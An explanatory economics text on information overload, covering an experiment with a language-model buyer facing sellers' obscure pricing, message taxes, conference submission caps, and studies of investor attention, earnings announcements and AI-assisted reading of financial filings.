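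Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, studied how sellers would adapt if AI agents did the buying. In a simulated market, two sellers offered subscriptions with monthly charges, free allowances, conditional credits and set-up fees. Each seller chose a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three wordings. The first stated the terms directly, the second reordered the clauses, and the third gave some amounts per year or per hundred units, which the buyer had to convert. All three wordings disclosed every term, and the wording did not change the price.

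A language model, acting as the buyer, then chose one of the offers or neither. Ning tested the model with different kinds of help on all 81 combinations of the sellers' choices in 48 scenarios. In one version, the model wrote formulas for the total prices, and a calculator computed and compared them. In another, the model received the correct totals but compared them itself. Ning then calculated which markups and wordings would be in the sellers' interests, given the buyer's mistakes, and picked the stable outcome that was worst for the buyer.

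| Buyer | Share of best choices | Buyer's average gain, all offers equally common | Buyer's gain when sellers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, short reasoning | 33% | −2.4 | −31.0 |
| Unaided, longer reasoning | 58% | 15.3 | −1.1 |
| With a calculator | 84% | 31.9 | 32.9 |
| With correct totals | 69% | 26.9 | 53.1 |

The buyer with the calculator chose better from a fixed set of offers, but the buyer who knew the correct totals did better once sellers adapted. Both sellers added a markup of 4 and reordered their clauses when the buyer had the calculator, but charged no markup when the buyer knew the totals. When the rival used the markup and reordered its clauses, a seller with the same markup made an average profit of 28.2 with reordered clauses, compared with 17.7 with direct wording.

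In one case, the calculator chose the worse of two services because the model had left some charges out of its formulas. The services were worth 288 and 348 to the buyer and cost 166.8 and 288, so the first was the better deal by 61.2. The calculator's arithmetic was correct, but the incomplete formulas gave prices of 129 and 162, which made the second service look better.

The advantage of totals over the calculator is uncertain. When Ning repeatedly resampled the scenarios and recalculated the sellers' choices, the difference ranged from −13 to 34. Totals and the calculator each did better than longer reasoning alone in almost every resample. The correct totals were also supplied, whereas a real regulator or shopping service would have to calculate them.

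No actual sellers took part, so the experiment shows that obscure wording would have been profitable, but not that companies use it. The buyer was Qwen3-8B, a small model far less capable than the best models of 2026. Ning proves that obscure wording is never profitable against a buyer who compares prices perfectly, but choosing correctly most of the time may not be enough to prevent a loss. With a much longer reasoning limit, the model chose correctly 87% of the time in twelve of the scenarios, but it still had a small loss in the worst outcome with adapting sellers.

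### Charging the sender

Each message uses attention that other senders could have had, and no sender has a reason to hold back. Economists compare this to a fishing ground that anyone may use. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, proposed making messages more expensive to send, so that senders do more to sort out which ones are worth reading. Senders can do this more easily because they know what their messages contain, while receivers have to open them to find out.

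A tax on messages can even benefit the senders who pay it. Suppose two companies can write to Ann and Ben, who each have time to read one message. The first company earns 10 if Ann reads its message and 2 if Ben does, and for the second company the figures are reversed. If sending is free, both companies write to both people. Each message has an even chance of being read, so each company earns $5 + 1 = 6$ on average. With a tax of 1.5 a message, writing to the less interested person brings in an average of only 1, so the companies stop doing it. Each company then writes to one person, who always reads the message, and earns 8.5 after tax.

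The companies need to know who is interested. If neither could tell Ann from Ben, each would keep writing to both people and lose the money it paid in tax. Van Zandt shows that when communication is cheap, a tax benefits every sender if their information about receivers is accurate enough or if they get the revenue back in equal payments that don't depend on how much they send. He also suggested auctions for attention.

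In Van Zandt's model, each person can read a fixed number of messages. Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, let the reader decide how many to open, knowing what messages are worth on average. Senders differ in how much they earn when someone reads their message, and they keep entering until the least profitable one only just covers its costs. If $n$ senders write, the reader opens $r$ messages at random and sending costs $c$, then

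$$\frac{r}{n}\,\pi(n) = c,$$

where $\pi(n)$ is what the least profitable active sender earns from a message that the reader opens.

Suppose that 100 companies could write to a household that opens 20 messages. The most profitable company earns about 10 if the household opens its message, and each company after it earns 0.1 less than the one before. The actual cost of sending a message is 0.5, and any price above that includes a tax.

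| Price of sending a message | Messages sent | Chance of being opened | Senders' earnings from opened messages | Gain to senders and tax collector together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 25% | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 50 | 40% | 150 | 125 |
| 8 | 20 | 100% | 180 | 170 |

The total gain rises because the household opens messages from more profitable senders and fewer messages go to waste. But at a price of 2, the senders earn 150 and pay 100 in tax, which leaves them with 50 instead of 80. They lose from the tax unless they get the money back, because they have no better-matched household to concentrate on.

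In this example the household gains nothing, because every message is worth the same to it. If the messages that earn senders less are also less useful to the household, a tax raises the average quality of its mail, and the household opens more of it. If the price is above 8, however, the household receives fewer messages than it wants to open, and the best policy is to subsidise senders.

A tax alone can't produce the best outcome when there is congestion, because readers ignore what senders gain and so open too few messages. Anderson and de Palma would combine the tax with a payment for reading, but they note that people could claim the payment without reading anything. Broadcasters avoid this problem by offering better programmes or prizes for attentive listeners.

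Anderson and de Palma also discuss several practical ways to limit messages. Bill Gates suggested postage of a penny or less per e-mail, which most people would hardly notice. One network of hijacked computers in 2008 could send 10 billion messages a day, which at a penny each would have cost its owner $100 million a day. Another proposal requires senders to post a bond, which they get back only if the recipient likes the message. Junk mail, however, has often been cheaper to send than other mail. The US Postal Service charged as little as 13.1 cents for a piece of bulk mail when a first-class letter cost 42 cents.

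People can also refuse messages altogether, as Americans can by joining the Do Not Call list for telemarketers. In Anderson and de Palma's model, letting people opt out is better than banning the calls, but too many people opt out because they ignore the callers' lost profits. Whether the list is better than unrestricted calling depends on how annoying the calls are. If they are moderately annoying, letting a single company control access, as a television network does with adverts, works better than letting each person charge for being contacted.

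*Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age* (2012) concludes that there is too much advertising overall but that it is divided optimally among industries. If so, congestion gives a regulator no reason to tax one industry's adverts more than another's. These results all come from models that assume a sender's profit measures the benefit of a message to society, which probably overstates the benefit of spam.

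### Capping submissions

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for its 2027 meeting. AI tools have made papers easier to produce, and the organisers feared that too many submissions would prevent the committee from having meaningful discussions. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 or more. The public list for STOC 2027 contains 1,665.

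The cap makes prolific authors choose their best work, as Van Zandt's tax makes companies choose their best prospects. But the cap doesn't affect the many people who submit one or two papers each. Nobody knows how many papers would have been submitted without it.

The STOC call for papers also requires authors to post each paper publicly and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining it. The video is meant to ensure that authors understand their results, but it also acts like a tax on every submission, except that it raises no revenue and authors lose the time even if nobody watches.

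Limits on submissions per author can cause conferences to reject more papers than necessary. According to *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025), several large AI conferences allow between 7 and 25 submissions per author. When an author exceeds the limit, they typically reject the excess papers, often keeping those with the lowest submission numbers. Suppose the limit is seven and two researchers have eight papers each, including one they wrote together. Rejecting the joint paper would bring both within the limit, but if they submitted it early, the conference keeps it and rejects a later paper from each. Using eleven years of data from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, *Accept More, Reject Less* finds that a better choice of which papers to reject could cut unnecessary rejections by up to 19%.

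For its 2027 meeting, ICLR allows authors to submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. Such a paper adds to the reviewing workload without adding anyone who could share it.

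## What does limited processing capacity do to investors and market prices?

Limited processing capacity makes share prices slow to respond to some news. It also leads individual investors to rely on broad categories, a few companies they know well or the default option. Overload can affect prices less than it affects individual investors, because a price can reflect news that most investors never read. Economists disagree about how well real prices reflect such news, and some of the best-known evidence that distracted investors move prices has turned out to be weak.

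### Informational efficiency

A market is informationally efficient when its prices reflect all available relevant information. Suppose a company whose shares trade at $50 announces a contract that adds $2 to the value of each share. In an efficient market the price rises to $52 almost at once, and someone who reads the announcement that evening can no longer profit from it.

In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama listed three conditions that together guarantee an efficient market: trading costs nothing, information is free to everyone, and everyone agrees on what the information means for prices. Markets can be efficient without them. If enough investors know about the contract, they will keep buying until the price reaches $52. The others can then ignore the announcement and still pay a fair price. So most investors can be overloaded without affecting prices, as long as somebody reads the news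 and can trade on it.

### The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that full efficiency would remove traders' reason to gather information. If prices already reflected everything, traders who had paid for information could not earn the money back, so they would stop paying. But if nobody paid, prices would reflect none of the information and the first trader to buy some would profit, so the market can't settle at either extreme.

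In their model, the payoff of a share has two parts. Traders can learn the first part by paying a cost $c$, and nobody can foresee the second. Traders who learn that the first part is high buy more shares. This raises the price, so others can learn something from it without paying. But the price also depends on the supply of shares, which varies at random, so traders who haven't paid can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage of shares.

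As more traders pay for information, the market price reveals more of it, and each trader gains less by paying. The market settles when paying and not paying are equally attractive. For the traders in the model, those who rely on the price then face $e^{2ac}$ times as much variance as those who have paid, where $a$ measures how strongly traders dislike risk and $c$ is the cost of the information.

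Suppose the part that traders can learn has $n$ times the variance of the part they can't. If the second variance is 1, a trader who has paid faces a variance of 1. A trader who relies on the price faces $1 + n(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of the first part's variance that the price reveals. Setting this equal to $e^{2ac}$ gives

$$s = 1 - \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}.$$

The table shows the result when the two parts are equally uncertain, so that $n = 1$.

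| Cost of information times risk aversion, $ac$ | Share of the learnable part that the price reveals |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 51% |
| 0.3 | 18% |
| 0.35 or more | 0%, because nobody pays |

The formula, which applies as long as some traders pay for information and others don't, does not include the amount of random variation in supply. More variation makes the price harder to interpret, which makes information more valuable, so more traders pay for it until the price reveals as much as before. With no random variation, the price would reveal everything as soon as anyone paid, and the model would have no equilibrium.

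Fama's followers knew that free information was enough to make markets efficient, and Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that it is also necessary. Anyone can download a company's accounts for free, but a trader may spend a day studying them. If this effort counts as a cost, the argument also applies to public information, and prices will fall short of full efficiency even when every document is free.

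### Can there be too much information for any trader?

Pernagallo and Torrisi built a model around the cost of processing. They assume that all three of Fama's conditions hold, so that information is free to obtain, and let each trader choose how much of it to use. An investment gains $W$ if it succeeds and loses $L$ if it fails. A trader who uses an amount $i$ of information believes that it will succeed with probability $p(i)$ and has a processing cost of $\xi(i)$. Her expected utility is

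$$U(i) = p(i)\,W - (1 - p(i))\,L - \xi(i).$$

The probability rises more and more slowly as she learns more, because the first facts help most. The processing cost rises faster and faster.

For example, suppose that $W$ and $L$ are both 10, that $p(i) = 1 - e^{-i}$ and that $\xi(i) = i^2$. Then $U(i) = 10 - 20e^{-i} - i^2$.

| Information used | Believed chance of success | Expected gain before processing cost | Processing cost | Expected utility |
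|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | −2.1 | 0.25 | −2.4 |
| 1 | 63% | 2.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1.75 | 83% | 6.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 95% | 9.0 | 9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 99% | 9.9 | 25 | −15.1 |

The best amount is where a little more information would add as much to the processing cost as to the expected gain, which happens when $20e^{-i} = 2i$, or at about 1.75 units. The trader uses all the information if only one unit exists, but if there are five she stops at 1.75 and leaves about two-thirds unread.

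Pernagallo and Torrisi call a market efficient if all traders, or enough of them, use all the available information. A few traders with low processing costs can therefore keep it efficient. In the example, a trader whose costs were a tenth as high would use 3.4 units of information, and one whose costs were a hundredth as high would use 5.2, enough to handle all five.

Their main theorem is that no market can be efficient once there is enough information. The proof has three steps.

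1. However much a trader knows, her expected gain before processing cost can't exceed $W$, so $U(i) \le W - \xi(i)$.
2. Because $\xi$ rises at an increasing rate, it eventually exceeds any limit, so $U(i)$ falls without limit as $i$ grows. Each trader therefore has a finite best amount of information.
3. Take the trader with the largest best amount. If the market contains more information than that, neither she nor anyone else will use all of it, so the market is not efficient by their definition.

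Computers don't change this conclusion, because any computer can store and process only a finite amount of information. But they raise the threshold at which it applies, and Pernagallo and Torrisi accept that computers may be enough to restore efficiency in many real markets.

The theorem follows from its assumptions, but it shows less about prices than it seems to, because the model contains no price. It defines efficiency by how much each trader knows, while a price could combine information that different traders have processed. Suppose that a share is worth $100, plus $2 for each good piece of news and minus $2 for each bad one, and that five traders each read a different piece. Each buys if the news is good, which raises the price by $2, or sells if it is bad, which lowers the price by $2. With three good pieces and two bad ones, the price ends at $102, the correct value, although each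 trader has read only a fifth of the news.

Real trading is messier than this example, and random trades would blur the result as they do in the Grossman-Stiglitz model. But the example shows that market prices can reflect more information than any one trader has. The theorem would still hold in a weaker form. A thousand traders who each process 1.75 units can cover at most 1,750 units, even if no two read the same news, so any news beyond that will go unread.

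The probability $p(i)$ is only what the trader believes. Pernagallo and Torrisi made it subjective to avoid a contradiction, because public information can't help anyone beat an efficient market. The model therefore explains how much traders choose to read, but not whether reading improves their results or how far prices stray from true values when they stop.

As in rational inattention, extra information doesn't harm the trader, because she can freely ignore it. If prices depended on what she and others like her had read, they would be no less accurate than before, but they would reflect a smaller share of the available information.

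### Market news or company news?

If investors can't process everything, prices will depend on what they choose to read. *Investor Attention, Overconfidence and Category Learning* (Peng and Xiong, 2005) models an investor with a fixed processing capacity who owns shares in many companies. Each company's dividend is the sum of a market factor, an industry factor and a factor specific to that company. The investor divides her capacity among these factors to make her total dividends as predictable as possible.

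Suppose an investor holds one share in each of 100 companies, ten in each of ten industries, and every factor has a variance of 1. The market factor affects all 100 dividends, so it adds $100^2$, or 10,000, to the variance of her total dividends. Each industry factor adds $10^2$, or 100, and each company factor adds 1. She should always use her next unit of capacity on the factor that contributes the most remaining variance, starting with the market factor.

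She therefore begins with the market, using 3.3 bits to reduce its contribution to 100. She then divides her capacity among the market and the ten industries until each contributes 1, which brings her to a total of about 40 bits. It makes sense for her to read about individual companies only after that. If she has less than 40 bits of capacity, she treats all the companies in an industry alike.

Peng and Xiong cite a study of companies that added "dot.com" to their names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares returned an average of 74 percentage points more than the market's movement would predict, and even companies that had not changed their business gained. Investors seem to have judged the companies by category, though speculators who expected others to do so may also have bought the shares.

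Peng and Xiong combine limited attention with overconfidence to explain why share prices often move together more than companies' profits do. Limited attention alone isn't enough, because when an investor interprets information correctly, getting it earlier mainly changes when the price moves. The investor in their model overestimates how much she has learned and overreacts to it. Since she has learned mostly about the market and whole industries, her overreactions push many prices in the same direction. The model also predicts that shares will move together less as information technology improves, because investors will then have capacity to spare for individual companies. Correlations between American shares fell over the last decades of the twentieth century, but this is weak support because so many other things changed in that period.

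Peng and Xiong's model has one representative investor, who must hold every share and can't learn from prices. They defend the second assumption by arguing that learning from prices also takes attention. To understand why a price has risen, an investor has to know who is trading and why, and small investors rarely know this.

### Why would an investor hold only a few shares?

Many households own shares in only a few companies, although spreading their money over many would reduce their risk. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2009), in *Information Acquisition and Under-Diversification*, showed that limited capacity could make this sensible for an investor who can choose both what to learn about and what to buy. Knowing more about a company makes its shares less risky for her, so she wants to hold more of them, and holding more increases what she gains from learning about the company.

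Suppose an investor has one bit of capacity and two equally uncertain shares, each with a variance of 1. If she uses the bit on one share, its variance falls to 0.25 and the other's stays at 1. If she splits the bit evenly, both variances fall to 0.5. The café owner, who must forecast both drinks, would split it because the variances then add up to 1 instead of 1.25.

In one version of the model, the investor's expected gain instead depends on the sum of the shares' *precisions*, where precision is one divided by variance. Spending the whole bit on one share gives precisions of 4 and 1, which add up to 5, while splitting it gives 2 and 2, which add up to 4. She therefore does best to specialise in the share with the highest expected return relative to its risk. Her portfolio then consists of the diversified one she would have held anyway, plus an extra holding in the share she has studied.

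This conclusion depends on assumptions that are hard to check. It holds if the investor prefers to resolve uncertainty early, or if her willingness to take risks grows with her wealth in a particular way. With another common kind of risk aversion, she is indifferent between specialising and spreading her attention. If capacity limits the sum of the precisions instead of the number of bits, she spreads her attention and learns most about the riskiest shares. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp acknowledge that one version of their theory can justify almost any portfolio, so a concentrated portfolio is not by itself evidence for the theory.

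A better test is whether specialists choose well. In 2008, Zoran Ivković, Clemens Sialm and Scott Weisbenner found that American households with only a few stocks in their brokerage accounts made better trades than more diversified households, especially if their accounts were large. This fits the idea that they knew something about the companies they picked. It is little evidence that owners of small accounts had such knowledge, and they may simply have taken unnecessary risks.

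Specialisation also affects how much prices can reveal. In a technical appendix, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp let prices respond to what investors learn. Information about a share is then worth less when many others already have it, so each investor wants to study what the rest are ignoring, and even identical investors end up learning different things. Pernagallo and Torrisi's theorem has little bearing on such a market, because its traders study different things. Peng and Xiong are less optimistic about small investors, who tend to read the same newspapers and analysts' reports. When a source is wrong, all its readers make the same mistake, so their errors don't cancel out.

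### Days with many earnings announcements

Investors sometimes overlook information that is already public. Peng and Xiong cite EntreMed, a small biotechnology company whose shares rose by more than 300% in a day after *The New York Times* reported on its cancer drug. The journal *Nature* had published the same story more than five months earlier. Such cases don't show whether having too much to read regularly leads investors to misprice stocks.

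If investors' processing capacity is limited, the share price of a company that reports earnings on a crowded day should respond less at first and more later, as investors catch up. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2007), in *Driven to Distraction*, tested this with the quarterly earnings announcements of American companies from 1995 to 2004. An average day had 121 announcements, but about one day in ten had 20 or fewer and one in ten had 290 or more.

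They measured each surprise as the difference between a company's earnings and analysts' median forecast, divided by the share price. They then compared the 10% of announcements with the best surprises to the 10% with the worst. The table shows how much better the first group's shares did than the second's, adjusted for company size and type. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Announcements on the same day | Gap in returns over the first two days | Further gap over the next 60 trading days | Share of the response that came late |
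|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest (bottom tenth) | 7.07% | 2.81% | 28% |
| Most (top tenth) | 5.67% | 7.41% | 57% |

Both differences between quiet and busy days were statistically significant. Trading volume also responded less on busy days. After controls for company size, the number of analysts, the day of the week and other factors, the initial price response was about 20% less sensitive to the surprise on the busiest days than on the quietest.

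Two details support distraction as the explanation. Announcements from other industries weakened the response more than announcements from the same industry, which may help investors interpret the news. Busy days also weakened the early response but strengthened the later one, which is hard to explain another way. If earnings were less informative on those days, both responses should be weaker.

Other details fit the distraction explanation less well. The total response was larger on busy days, at 13.1% against 9.9%, but distraction should only postpone a response. The later response also didn't rise steadily from the quietest days to the busiest. Companies that report on busy days are larger on average, and they may differ in ways that the controls miss.

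Hirshleifer and colleagues also calculated what an investor could have earned by buying companies with good surprises and selling those with bad ones. This strategy earned 1.64% a month on announcements from the busiest days, after adjustment for common sources of risk. On announcements from the quietest days it earned 0.77%, which was too little to distinguish from chance. If the gain was real, professional investors had good reason to read the neglected announcements, and doing so would gradually have eliminated the gain.

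### Are investors distracted on Fridays?

In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2008) tested whether investors pay less attention just before the weekend. They compared 8,166 Friday announcements with 135,417 on other weekdays between 1995 and 2006. The immediate price response to Friday announcements was 15% weaker and the delayed response 70% stronger. About 60% of the total response was delayed on Fridays, compared with 40% on other days, and trading volume was 8% lower.

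In their model, alert investors don't correct the price at once because each extra share they buy adds to their risk. Suppose an announcement adds $1 to the value of a share, but some investors haven't noticed it. To raise the price by the full dollar, the alert investors would have to buy from everyone willing to sell for less. They stop before that point, and the price rises the rest of the way when the distracted investors catch up.

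The share of investors who were distracted is at least as large as the share of the response that was delayed, because investors who have read the announcement face less uncertainty and so trade more heavily. If distracted investors faced twice as much uncertainty as the rest, for example, 57% of investors would have to be distracted to delay 40% of the response. By this reasoning, at least 60% of investors were distracted on Fridays and at least 40% on other days.

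In *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, Vedrashko (2016) describes research with Roni Michaely and Amir Rubin that points to another explanation for the weaker average response to Friday announcements. Companies choose when to make announcements, and those that choose Fridays may differ from the rest. Suppose that some companies' shares always move by 4% on important news and others' by 6%. If only companies in the first group report on Fridays, and they make a tenth of the announcements on other days, the average response is 4% on Fridays and 5.8% on other days, even though no company gets a weaker response on Fridays.

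To check this, the three researchers first compared companies that had made at least one Friday announcement with companies that had made none, using only announcements from Monday to Thursday. The Friday group got weaker responses on those days too. Within the Friday group, responses were no weaker on Fridays than on other days. They got the same result for earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and sales of new shares.

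DellaVigna and Pollet had anticipated the problem, and their results held when they controlled for company size and other characteristics. But they admitted that they could not fully control for differences between companies. According to the abstract of a seminar that Michaely gave at the Tinbergen Institute, the Friday effect on earnings disappears when researchers compare each company only with itself.

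The dispute is not entirely over. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, interpret the American evidence as showing that the Friday effect for earnings remains after the correction, while the other Friday effects disappear. They found no sign of Friday inattention in Australia, where listed companies must disclose important news continuously.

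Managers may still believe that bad news gets less attention on a Friday. *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko, 2016) reports that companies announce their worst earnings on Friday evenings, and that insiders then trade in the direction of the news. The largest delayed responses also follow these announcements. But according to the seminar abstract, the same companies get a similar response on other evenings, so choosing Friday may not gain them much.

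The evidence that investors are distracted on crowded days is better than the evidence that they are distracted on Fridays, but the Friday dispute weakens both. Companies also choose whether to report on a crowded day, so the most convincing test would follow the same company as the number of competing announcements changed for reasons outside its control.

### Fund menus and default options

Small investors don't need to follow company news, but many have to choose funds for their retirement savings. Julie Agnew and Lisa Szykman (2005) ran two experiments on how people make this choice. They measured overload by asking participants how overwhelmed they felt. According to Pernagallo and Torrisi's summary, this feeling depended on financial knowledge, how the information was laid out, the number of funds and how similar they were.

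In one experiment, 20% of participants with little financial knowledge accepted the default allocation, compared with 2% of those with more knowledge. Pernagallo and Torrisi compare people who take the default to a diner who orders a Margherita from a long pizza menu. They conclude that taking the default is very often the wrong decision, but that depends on the default. A worker who can't tell sixty funds apart may do better with a cheap, diversified default than with a fund picked at random. At the time, though, the default in many American retirement plans was a very safe fund with low returns, which suited young workers badly.

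Long menus may also keep people from saving at all. Sheena Iyengar, Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang (2004) studied the records of almost 800,000 employees in 647 American retirement plans. Participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds on a plan's menu. Choice overload does more harm here than in a jam shop, because employees who don't join often lose a contribution from their employer. The researchers compared different plans instead of changing the menu of one plan, so other differences between employers could explain part of the gap.

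### Does overload raise returns?

In *Effects of Information Overload on Financial Markets* (2023), Alejandro Bernales, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer studied whether overload affects the whole market, using a daily index of overload built from text analysis of *The New York Times* from 1885 onwards. When the index was high, investors traded less, and market returns were higher for up to 18 months afterwards. The pattern remained after they controlled for the usual predictors of returns and other news-based measures.

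In their model, higher returns come from investors' uncertainty. Overloaded investors learn less about what shares are worth, and they accept this extra risk only if they can buy at a lower price. Suppose a share will be worth $105 in a year on average. Investors who want a 5% return will pay $100 for it, while those who want 7% will pay about $98. Buyers at the lower price earn more on average, but a company that sells new shares gets less for them. The effect was strongest for small, volatile and unprofitable companies, which are probably the hardest to assess.

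This claim differs from the one about earnings announcements, because late responses mean that prices did not yet reflect some available information, whereas a higher required return can be a reasonable reaction to real uncertainty. The evidence is also limited, because a newspaper carries more news during wars and financial crises, when investors have other reasons to want higher returns, and controls cannot fully remove these. A record of almost 140 years also contains only about ninety separate 18-month periods. And the index measures the news that arrives, not investors' capacity to process it, which telephones, computers and professional analysts must have increased enormously since 1885.

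### When machines do the reading

If prices respond late because people can't read fast enough, computers should make them respond sooner. Charles Martineau (2022), in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, found that American share prices now reflect earnings surprises on the day of the announcement. The delayed response had vanished by 2006 for large companies and disappeared more recently for the smallest. The studies of crowded days and Fridays use data ending in 2004 and 2006, so their findings may not apply to today's market. Automated trading is a plausible cause of the change, though lower trading costs and investors who had read the research could also have removed the delay.

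Making information easier for small investors to process doesn't necessarily make prices respond to it faster. In 2014 the Associated Press, a news agency, began publishing computer-written articles about the earnings of companies, including many that its reporters had rarely covered. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu (2018) found that the articles increased trading in these companies' shares but did not change how quickly prices responded to the earnings. Professionals had probably already acted on the figures by the time an article appeared.

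Language models can read long documents as well as figures. In *Bloated Disclosures*, first circulated in 2023, Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev used ChatGPT to summarise companies' annual reports and the transcripts of their calls with investors. The summaries were much shorter, and their tone explained the market's reaction better than the tone of the originals did. Prices were also less efficient for companies whose documents contained more padding. This suggests that padding obscures relevant information, but companies with complicated problems may write longer documents, and the comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

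Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on it. Outages are unrelated to any particular company's prospects, so they come close to an experiment. Trading fell during outages, especially in the shares of companies that had released news just before or during them. The gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell also narrowed. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that their customers know more than they do, so the change suggests that the missing traders were well informed. Over longer periods, prices were more informative for the companies whose trading depended most on ChatGPT, but this is only a correlation.

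Companies adapt their filings to software that reads them. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, found that companies whose filings computers download often made those filings easier for software to read. After researchers published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents in 2011, these companies also began to avoid those words. Software that only counts words would then rate a bad year as better than it was. A language model is harder to mislead by swapping single words, but companies can also test their drafts on a language model before publishing them.

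Machines also make it more likely that many investors rely on the same source, which is the problem that Peng and Xiong raised about newspapers. Suppose that 100 investors each misjudge a share's value by about $10, independently of one another. The average of their estimates will be off by only about $1. If all 100 rely on the same model's summary and make the same $10 mistake, each saves hours of reading, but their average will be off by $10. A trader who reads the original document could profit from the mistake, so the incentive that Grossman and Stiglitz described would still exist, but she would have to spend hours reading.
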